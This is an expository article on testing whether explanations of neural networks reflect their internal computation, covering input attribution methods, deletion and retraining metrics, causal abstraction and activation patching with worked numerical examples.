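# Causal intervention tests of whether explanations reflect a model's internal computation

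## Post-hoc explanations and the tests that perturb the input

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced afterwards by a method that leaves the model unchanged. It may be a heat-map over an image, a score for each word of a prompt, a diagram of the network's parts and their roles, or a paragraph in which a language model describes its own reasoning. People use such explanations to predict behaviour, such as whether changing a word will change the answer, and to draw conclusions about mechanism, such as which intermediate step led to the answer. An explanation can be right about behaviour and wrong about mechanism, because different computations can produce the same outputs. Causal intervention tests address the mechanism. A researcher stops the network partway through a run, overwrites some of the values it has computed, and compares what happens next with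 what should happen if the explanation is correct. These tests developed alongside an older kind that changes only the input and takes fewer resources to run.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments concern language models, and nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at the end of a sentence can include information about the subject at its start. The layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small fully connected network)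 processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. Any value, or vector of values, between input and output is an activation. Image classifiers have different components, but they also have activations and produce a logit for each class.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

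Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Much of this literature relies on that distinction. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

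Neither users' performance nor their ratings can show whether an explanation is faithful. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. Human ratings fail because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and wouldn't need one.

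Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Explanations simplify, so a determined critic can always find an input where one is unfaithful. They called for degrees of faithfulness, by task or by region of the input space, but left the field to work out how to measure them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes this graded view.

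### Five ways to score an input

An input attribution gives each token or pixel a score for its contribution to the output. Here $f(x)$ is the output of interest, usually one logit or probability, and $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature of the input $x$. Most methods need a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) organises the field around choices like that one. Its running example, which can be worked by hand, is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is 1.

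**Gradient times input** multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Here both slopes are 1, so each feature scores 1 and the scores sum to 2, twice the output. The method takes little compute, but it uses only the slope at the input. For $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at $x=1$ is 0.034, so the only feature appears nearly irrelevant.

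**Integrated gradients (IG)** repairs this by averaging slopes along the straight line from baseline to input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method. Write $z(\alpha)$ for the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along that line, so that $z(0)$ is the baseline and $z(1)$ the input, and $s_i$ for the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$. The score is then

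$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 s_i\bigl(z(\alpha)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. For the product with baseline $(0,0)$, the slope in each feature is $\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. This slope averages 1/2 along the path, so each feature scores 1/2. If the baseline is $(1,0)$ instead, the scores are 0 and 1, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline.

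**Shapley values**, which the SHAP family of methods computes or approximates, come from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $d$ the number of features. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. In words: add the features one at a time in every possible order, and average what feature $i$ contributes on arrival. In the product, whichever feature arrives second contributes 1 and the other nothing, so each averages 1/2. An exact answer takes $2^d$ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, hence the approximations. Agreement with IG is not guaranteed. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues note that IG assigns the whole output to $x_1$,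 while Shapley values split it evenly. They call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

**Occlusion** removes a feature or patch and measures the drop in the output, $f(x)-f(x_{\text{without }i})$. Removing either factor of the product reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each factor scores 1.

**LIME** removes many random subsets of the features and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to inputs near the original. The fitted coefficients are the scores. If all four subsets of the two features count equally, the coefficients are 1/2 each. If the case where both features are missing gets no weight, they are 1 each.

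| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion (replace with 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG, baseline (0,0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| IG, baseline (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley, baseline (0,0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each of these rows is a correct answer to a different question about a function with two inputs and one multiplication. Explanations of real models also vary widely. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey hold that when methods use different baselines or notions of absence, their disagreement reflects those choices and is not evidence about the model. That seems right, and it means that comparing heat-maps with one another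 can't show which of them is faithful, so they have to be checked against something else.

### Scoring the scores by removing input

The usual check is to remove what the attribution ranks highest and see whether the output moves. For text, the standard pair of metrics is comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, write both as a drop in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

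$$f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(\text{Replace}(x,e))_{\hat{y}}$$

where $e$ marks the tokens to keep and Replace overwrites the rest with something uninformative. For comprehensiveness, $e$ drops the top-ranked tokens, and a large drop in confidence is good. For sufficiency, $e$ keeps only the top-ranked tokens, and a small drop is good. Hase and colleagues average each over several proportions, removing (or keeping) 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens.

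For images, the equivalent test uses a pair of curves. A deletion curve plots the class probability as pixels are removed from the full image in order of their scores, and an insertion curve plots it as pixels are added to a blank or blurred image in the same order. With a good ranking, the probability falls quickly under deletion and rises quickly under insertion. The area under each curve summarizes the result.

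In a hypothetical example, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to "dog" for a photograph divided into five patches. To plot deletion curves, a researcher greys out the patches one by one, once in the order an attribution method ranks them and once in random order.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution's order | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
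| Random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Each step removes one fifth of the image. By the trapezoid rule, the area under the attribution's curve is 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.32, compared with 0.56 for the random order. Lower is better, so the attribution does better than the random order. The same curve also gives comprehensiveness, which is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 after two patches are removed.

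A related metric uses the scores themselves instead of their ranking. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes fidelity as the correlation, over many sets of features, between the sum of a set's scores and the change in output when those features are set to baseline values.

Researchers still score attributions for large language models in this way, usually with whole sentences as the unit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes sentences from the input and plots the probability of the model's generation; on two datasets its method won all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11 per cent over a simpler attribution. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts comprehensiveness and sufficiency to generated text and runs into a difficulty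 that classifiers rarely pose. Take away the sentence that states a fact, and the model may produce the fact anyway from what it memorised in training. The score then suggests that the sentence didn't matter, even if the model did use it in the original run. (A close relative of this problem is pathway rerouting, in which a perturbed input regains the original output through internal features that did not support the original prediction.)

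### Deleting a token is already a causal intervention

Input tests are causal, just as internal tests are. If a researcher deletes one token and reruns the same network, the deletion caused any change in the output, because nothing else differed.

Some of the confusion arises because "causal" can refer to effects on the model's output or to effects in the world. Sarpong and Commey describe replacing absent features with reference values as a "hard intervention", but elsewhere in the same survey they class most attributions as associational. Their warning that these attributions are associational applies to the world outside the model. Lowering the blood pressure in a patient's record and watching a risk score fall is a valid experiment on the model, but it is not evidence that lowering the patient's blood pressure would make the patient safer.

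Input tests and activation tests are both causal. An input test changes the input and lets every later activation change as a result, while an activation test keeps the input fixed and changes activations inside the model.

### The trouble with unfamiliar inputs

A deletion experiment can mislead even though it is causal. In the invented curve, greying out the first patch lowered the predicted probability by 0.40. That may be because the patch held the dog's head, or because the classifier had never seen a photograph with a grey square in it and the square itself caused the drop. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern in 2017 and gave it as a reason to rely on axioms instead of perturbation tests.

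Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect could be. Their ResNet-50 image classifier scored 76.68% on clean ImageNet photographs. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the original network failed largely because the inputs were unfamiliar.

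Their remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). For each attribution method, they replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour, trained new networks from scratch on the modified images, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random pixels. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which pool many noisy estimates, were clearly better than random.

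This result is less damning than it seems because, as Hooker and colleagues concede, the retrained network is no longer the one the attribution explained. They also concede that redundancy can hide importance. If the original network relied on one region and another region carries the same information, the new network uses the other region and stays accurate. Their toy demonstration uses data with 16 features, of which four carry a weak signal while all 16 share a much stronger common noise. They removed the 12 signal-free features first, as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as a failure of the simple test. But a least-squares model on such data puts weight on the signal-free features to cancel the shared noise, so deleting them removes something that model used. ROAR measures what information the data contain for a new learner, which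 is worth knowing but isn't faithfulness to a given model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the metric.

Hase and colleagues accept that, for one trained model, the cause of a drop in confidence is unambiguous. They object that the drop can depend on factors nobody intended to measure. Suppose a model learns the sentiment of single words, and an explanation method replaces the word with a mask token that never appeared in that training. Every score then depends on the model's response to the mask token. Since the model had no data from which to learn that response, the initial weights and other chance factors in training determine it.

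They proposed Counterfactual Training, which adds to each training batch a copy of every input with most of its tokens removed at random and its label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing tokens. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, they also searched random subsets of tokens for the best (lowest) sufficiency score. For standard models the search reached −1.5, which means the chosen tokens alone made the model slightly more confident than the full text. For counterfactually trained models it got no lower than 15.4. The metric was easier to satisfy with standard models because inputs with missing tokens were unfamiliar to them, which made it easier to find a subset that produced extreme confidence.

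In the same experiments, trying random subsets and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. A method can therefore get a good score by searching for it directly, without any account of how the model works.

### The repairs as they stand in 2026

One family of repairs replaces the removed part of the input with realistic content, typically a sample from a generative model, so that the altered input still resembles real data. Sarpong and Commey point out that this introduces a second model whose own validity needs checking. In tests on text, when Hase and colleagues averaged predictions over replacements generated by a language model, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best simple replacement.

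The other family trains the model on missing input from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report on their own system, Steerling-8B, which learns by reconstructing text with randomly masked tokens and therefore has a trained representation of "no information at this position". This is more principled than greying out parts of the input after training, but it doesn't help with the many models that never saw a mask in training. The masked inputs may also still be somewhat unfamiliar to the model, because training masks tokens at random, whereas an attribution picks out particular ones.

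Sarpong and Commey's survey, whose literature search ended in April 2025, still lists distortion from unrealistic inputs as the main limitation of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It calls ROAR one of the more defensible criteria, though ROAR requires a great deal of computation. Sarpong and Commey warn against treating any single metric as authoritative, because the popular ones correlate only weakly with each other. They describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem.

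### Same outputs, different insides

Even if every altered input were as familiar to the model as its training data, input tests could not distinguish between networks that compute the same function in different ways. For example, suppose two networks both compute $x_1x_2$. Network A multiplies the inputs, while Network B computes $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$, subtracts the second from the first, and divides by four. Their outputs agree on every input, so every deletion has the same effect in both, and their deletion curves are identical. Their IG scores also agree by design, since Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks with identical outputs receive identical attributions.

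Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work on faithfulness assumes the contrary, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They did not endorse this assumption, and networks A and B are a counterexample. Telling the two networks apart requires access to their internal values. When network B runs on $(1,1)$, $(x_1+x_2)^2$ is 4. Overwriting that value with 1, its value on the input $(1,0)$, lowers the output from 1 to 0.25. Network A contains no such value to overwrite.

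## What an explanation predicts about the inside of a model

Network B's formula predicts the drop to 0.25. If the output had stayed at 1, the formula would have been a wrong description of that network, however well it matched the outputs. Every intervention test needs a prediction like this, fixed before the run, but most explanations don't come with one. A heat-map, for example, is a grid of numbers, and someone has to decide what it implies about a network whose activations have changed.

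### Four kinds of claim

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat-map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others, so a test can show it to be false. Other kinds of explanation imply different claims. In the table, ablating an activation means removing its information, for example by setting it to zero, and patching it means replacing it with its value from another run.

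| Explanation | Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | These tokens or pixels contributed most to the output, relative to a stated baseline | Replacing the top-ranked ones moves the output no more than replacing low-ranked ones |
| Score for an internal part | This attention head, neuron or feature contributed this much to the output | Ablating or patching the part changes the output by an amount unrelated to its score |
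| Proposed algorithm | The network computes this intermediate value here and uses it in this way | After the same swap in the network and in the algorithm, their outputs differ |
| Written reason | The model gave this answer because of the fact it cites | Replacing the internal information about that fact leaves the answer unchanged, or replacing information about something the reason omits changes it |

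These results are evidence against an explanation but don't disprove it, because a network may contain a backup component that takes over when a researcher disables another.

Scores for internal parts are the easiest to turn into numerical predictions. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds a graph that predicts how much each feature inside FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, influences each other feature. It tests these predictions by subtracting one feature's contribution at one position, leaving all other positions alone, and measuring how much the target feature changes. It runs this ablation in FLUX itself, not in the replacement model used for the graph, since the graph could otherwise pass by matching only the replacement.

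A written reason is harder to test because it doesn't specify where in the network to look. If a model writes that it rejected an applicant because of low income, a researcher must first find where the network represents income, and a failed test may only mean that they looked in the wrong place. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available faithfulness tests as proxies that rely on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

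Even an input attribution can leave its claim unclear. Suppose a film review reads "great, superb" and a classifier needs only one of the two words to predict "positive". An explanation that highlights only "great" scores perfectly on sufficiency, because that word alone supports the prediction, but zero on comprehensiveness, because deleting it changes nothing. The explanation is therefore right if it means that "great" was enough for the prediction, but wrong if it means that the model needed the word. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. (Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the attribution scores predict and the change that occurs.) They argue that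 the choice of criterion depends on what the explanation is for.

### What to fix before the run

Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and someone explains that the model used the fact that "keys" is plural. Turning this explanation into a prediction about the inside of the model requires five decisions.

- The researcher needs an output quantity, such as the logit of "are", its probability, or whether it is the top-ranked token. An intervention can lower a logit a good deal without changing the top token, so the same explanation may pass on one measure and fail on another.
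- The output needs a contrast. If an intervention raises the logits of "are" and "is" by 2 each, the logit of "are" has moved but the model's preference between the two words hasn't. An explanation about plurality should stand or fall on the difference between the two logits.
- The intervention needs a token position. The information starts at "keys", but attention heads can copy it to "cabinet", where the model makes its prediction. After they have done so, a swap at "keys" may have no effect even if the explanation is right.
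- It also needs a unit, which might be a whole residual-stream vector, one head's output, a single neuron or a direction. Too large a unit can make the test trivial. Copying the whole vector at the last position after the last layer always reproduces the other prompt's prediction, whatever the explanation.
- Finally, it needs a baseline, the value to write in. Zero removes everything the unit carried. The value from "The key to the cabinet" changes the number of the noun and little else.

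With these choices made, the explanation gives a falsifiable prediction that replacing the residual vector at "keys" after, say, layer 5 with the corresponding vector from the singular prompt will reduce the logit of "are" relative to that of "is".

### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in which Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B, gives a two-part definition of faithfulness that makes this exact. For a given intervention, let $\Delta\ell_y$ be the measured change in the logit of output token $y$, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell_y$ the change that the explanation's scores imply, worked out without running the altered network. The first condition, agreement, is that

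$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat{\Delta}\ell_y|\le\xi$$

for the interventions in a stated family, where $\xi$ is a tolerance. The second, validity, is that the model's training covered the states these interventions produce, or explicitly regularised the model for them.

If a feature has a score of 2.0 logits and ablating it lowers the logit by 1.7, the explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.5 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1. The result also depends on the family of interventions. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, occlusion gives each factor a score of 1, which correctly predicts the effect of setting either one to zero. Adding the scores predicts a drop of 2 when both are set to zero, but the actual drop is 1. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each factor a score of 1/2, which is correct for removing both and wrong by 1/2 for removing one. Which method is more faithful to the product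 therefore depends on which removals the test includes.

Madsen and colleagues separate input interventions, such as masking a token, from latent interventions, which edit an internal variable. A latent intervention is valid if its edits stay within activation ranges observed in the model or values sampled for the concept. Steerling-8B meets the agreement condition for its concepts with a tolerance of zero, because its last stage computes each logit as the sum of one contribution per concept and a remainder. This guarantee covers only the step from concepts to logits, not how the layers below produced the concepts, and Madsen and colleagues say they make no claim about every neuron or attention head.

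Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are accurate. In one of their examples, an internal variable labeled "sports" also encodes information about gender. Its score could correctly predict the effect of every edit even though the label misdescribes what the edit changes. Their definition of an inherently interpretable model therefore adds separate conditions on how accurate the descriptions are and how much of the prediction the named variables account for.

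They conclude that, for ordinary models, gradients, sparse autoencoders and written chains of thought fall short of the agreement condition, and perturbation methods fall short of the validity condition. Guide Labs, which builds the alternative to ordinary models, argues that ordinary training doesn't guarantee the two conditions. A particular explanation of a particular model may still meet the agreement condition, and this can be measured. Validity is harder to meet because ordinary training never exposes a language model to patched activations, so a literal reading would rule out most intervention experiments on existing models. An activation copied from another run is at least a value that the network produces on a real input, though perhaps never in combination with the other activations in the patched run.

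### The category-mistake objection

A user of integrated gradients could reply that latent interventions are irrelevant to the method. On this view, an input attribution describes only how the output depends on the input, so criticizing it for not matching the hidden layers is a category mistake.

The method's inventors, Sundararajan and colleagues, give this reply good support. They wrote that attribution work is intended to understand a network's "input-output behavior", and their axiom of implementation invariance requires that networks with identical outputs receive identical attributions. They argued that attribution assigns credit for the output to the input features, a task that makes no reference to implementation. Training can also reach different weights for the same function depending on initialisation, and they thought it undesirable for attributions to differ for that reason.

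IG satisfies the axiom because it uses only derivatives of the output with respect to the input, which depend only on the function the network computes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad as satisfying it too. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass scores backwards through the layers by special rules, do not satisfy it. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), each classification head in the test network is connected to only one cell of an image grid. Adding a layer with pairs of neurons whose contributions cancel leaves every output unchanged, but one version of LRP then moves nearly all of its attribution to the disconnected cells. A method can therefore depend on the implementation without describing it correctly.

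Some definitions of faithfulness also ignore differences in mechanism between models with the same outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg found a rule in use that counts an explanation method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. They derive this rule from the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason alike. Under the rule, a method would fail if it correctly reported that two models reach the same decisions by different mechanisms. In the framework that Shanklin and colleagues propose for input-based criteria, the only information a criterion can use about the model is its outputs on the original and comparison inputs, so it must give an explanation the same score for every network that computes the same function.

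*Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends the axiom by arguing that scores might otherwise reflect "unimportant aspects of model structure". The dispute is over whether those aspects are unimportant, since anyone asking about mechanism is studying the model's structure.

An addition example shows how much the axiom leaves out. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with a network that adds three numbers. The network might compute $x+y$ first and then add $z$, whereas another network could compute $y+z$ first and then add $x$. The base input, whose run the researcher edits, is $(1,2,3)$. The source input, which supplies the replacement activation, is $(4,5,9)$.

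| | Network computing $(x+y)+z$ | Network computing $x+(y+z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the base input | 6 | 6 |
| IG scores from a zero baseline | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Hidden sum on the base input | 3 | 5 |
| Hidden sum on the source input | 9 | 14 |
| Output after copying in the source's hidden sum | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

The IG scores are identical because the output has a slope of 1 with respect to every input in both networks, so each input's score is its own value. Changing the input can't separate the networks either. Copying in the hidden sum from a source input can, but only if the source is suitable. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the swap with $(4,5,6)$, which would give 12 in both networks because its first and last numbers are each 3 greater than the base's. Their actual criterion is safer because it requires the network and the hypothesis to match for all pairs of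 inputs.

### What an input attribution can be held to

The scores 1, 2, 3 are correct for both networks, so the objection succeeds against anyone who would call them wrong for one. A user can check an input attribution against its definition and against the predictions about changed inputs that follow from that definition. For IG, the scores must satisfy completeness, and an input that the function ignores must get zero. The scores can't show which numbers the network adds first, or whether it forms an intermediate sum.

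That is enough for some purposes. US law requires lenders to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues hold that these reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. Two scoring networks that compute the same function would treat every applicant identically, so the rejected applicant would seem to gain nothing from learning which one the lender uses.

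Mechanism matters when someone wants to edit the network. If an engineer doubles the hidden sum, then on $(1,2,3)$ the network that adds $x$ and $y$ first outputs 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, and the other outputs 1 + 2 × 5 = 11. The two networks had the same attributions before the edit, so the engineer couldn't have used them to predict which result to expect. A developer who uses a heat-map to decide which part of a network to repair is using a claim about inputs to make a claim about internals.

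In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) say that people routinely take high insertion and deletion scores as proof that an explanation reflects the model's decision-making process. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) think methods that ignore a model's internals are best suited to giving what philosophers call functional understanding, which covers what a thing does but not how it does it. An attribution needs an internal test if its user presents it as the model's reasoning, but not if they present it as functional understanding.

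Another answer doesn't depend on readers making mistakes. An attribution explains one prediction on one input, but the insertion test scores it on other inputs, with most of the pixels missing. If the network recognises those images through different internal features, a high score is evidence about how it processes them, not about how it made the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan therefore distinguish output faithfulness (whether the highlighted pixels control the output) from internal faithfulness (whether they do so through the computation behind the original prediction). A defender of the attribution can consistently reply that it was only meant to show that the pixels are sufficient for the output, but this gives up the claim to explain how the network reached its original prediction.

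### Integrated gradients as a causal quantity

Nothing in this makes IG merely correlational. In an appendix, Geiger and colleagues rewrite the slope inside the IG formula as what it is by definition, the limit of

$$\frac{F(\text{point with unit } i \text{ raised by } \varepsilon)-F(\text{point})}{\varepsilon}$$

as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The numerator is the causal effect on the output of raising unit $i$ by $\varepsilon$ while all the other units keep their values. IG averages this limiting effect along the line from the baseline to the actual values, then multiplies by how far unit $i$ moved. The derivation works for hidden units as well as inputs, and a score for a hidden unit is already a claim about internals, so the category-mistake objection no longer protects it.

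Probes, which are small models trained to read information out of activations, lack this causal interpretation. Another of Geiger and colleagues' examples has three hidden units that hold $x+y$, $x+y+z$ and $z$, and only the unit holding $x+y+z$ connects to the output with a non-zero weight. A probe recovers $x+y$ perfectly from the first unit, even though that unit has no effect on the output. IG gives the unit a score of zero, which agrees with the intervention, since overwriting the unit doesn't change the output.

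IG scores and the effects of swapping activations also agreed in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge how two sentences relate logically, and computed IG scores for its first-layer activations on pairs of sentences that differed in one position. Scores were higher at that position than at randomly chosen matching positions, and the locations with large scores were also those where swapping activations had the effect that a proposed algorithm predicted.

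A correct causal score for a hidden unit doesn't show which inputs the unit combines, because the score is a single number. In the last example from Geiger and colleagues, a model takes four inputs. One hidden unit adds the first two, another adds the last two, and the output is the sum of the two units. On the base input $(3,4,5,2)$, both units hold 7, the output is 14, and IG gives each unit a score of 7. Interventions with the source input $(1,1,5,2)$, which differs from the base only in its first two numbers, tell the units apart. Copying in the first unit's value from the source lowers the output to 2 + 7 = 9, while copying in the second unit's value leaves it at 14. Geiger and colleagues say explicitly that this is not a flaw in IG, since both scores of 7 are correct.

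## Running an activation patching test

The networks in these examples are small enough to write out as formulas, so anyone can see what each hidden unit holds. A language model comes with no such formula. Activation patching makes the same kind of swap without one: a researcher copies an activation from one run into another and measures how far the output moves. (Making the swap in a proposed algorithm as well, and comparing the two outputs, turns the test into an interchange intervention.)

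Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. In a language model, the cause is a change to the prompt, the intermediate variable is an activation, and the outcome is the prediction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, trace the technique to Vig and colleagues, who used mediation analysis in 2020 to study gender bias in language models, and further back to Judea Pearl's work on causality. Conditions for this kind of analysis are much better than in medicine or economics because, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect*, the researcher knows the whole causal system down to its individual parameters and can read or overwrite any variable. The difficulty is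 that the parameters have no obvious meaning.

### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda's running example tests how a model recalls a fact. The "clean" prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris". The "corrupted" prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". There is nothing wrong with the corrupted prompt; the word only marks it as the one with the other answer. The test takes three runs:

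1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the value stored in the first run. All later layers then compute from the new value.

The corrupted prompt is the base input here, and the clean prompt is the source input. If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the copied activation was enough to change the answer.

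Usually one activation moves the output only part of the way, so the result needs a scale. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose LD is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The score is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch recovered three quarters of the gap in LD between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means that the patch didn't change LD, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean value. Scores can also fall outside this range. A patched LD of −2 gives −0.25, because the patch pushed the model further towards "Rome", and a patched LD of 4 gives 1.25. Scores for different activations needn't add up to 1. Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every head, or every layer and position,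 and plot the scores as a heatmap.

### What the two prompts have in common is invisible

A patching score concerns the difference between two prompts, so the second prompt determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the prompt's language, and pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates where it stores the landmark and recalls its city. To find what determines which attribute the model recalls, they compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

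Activation patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts. If the prompts are "Which country does Angela Merkel lead?" and "Which country does Joe Biden lead?", a head that detects that the answer must be a country has the same output in both runs. Copying that output from one run to the other changes nothing, so the head scores 0 however much the model relies on it.

When researchers patch by position, corresponding words must also occupy the same position in both prompts. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) studied how models tell a consequence from a contrast, using sentences in which "able" fits after "so" and "unable" fits after "yet", as in "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam". They gave both sentences of each pair the same number of words, so that an activation copied from "so" would replace the one at "yet".

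An older method creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. With noise, the patching effect in the MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with replacement, which hardly stood out. They recommend replacement because noise may put the model into internal states it never reaches on real text.

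The results also depend on which words the researcher corrupts. In a standard test task, a model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a set of components that together produce the behaviour. It includes three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they corrupted only the second "John". When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the test found all three.

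### Restoring is not the reverse of corrupting

The third run can instead copy a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call copying a clean activation into the corrupted run denoising. Denoising tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They call this difference "underrated", and two invented circuits illustrate why it matters.

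In the first circuit, heads A and B carry the same information, and either is enough to produce the clean answer. In the second, the model needs both heads. As before, LD is 3 when the circuit works and −1 when it doesn't. For the corrupting tests, the score is the share of this gap that the model loses.

| Test | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | LD 3, score 1 | LD −1, score 0 |
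| Restore both | LD 3, score 1 | LD 3, score 1 |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | LD 3, score 0 | LD −1, score 1 |
| Corrupt both | LD −1, score 1 | LD −1, score 1 |

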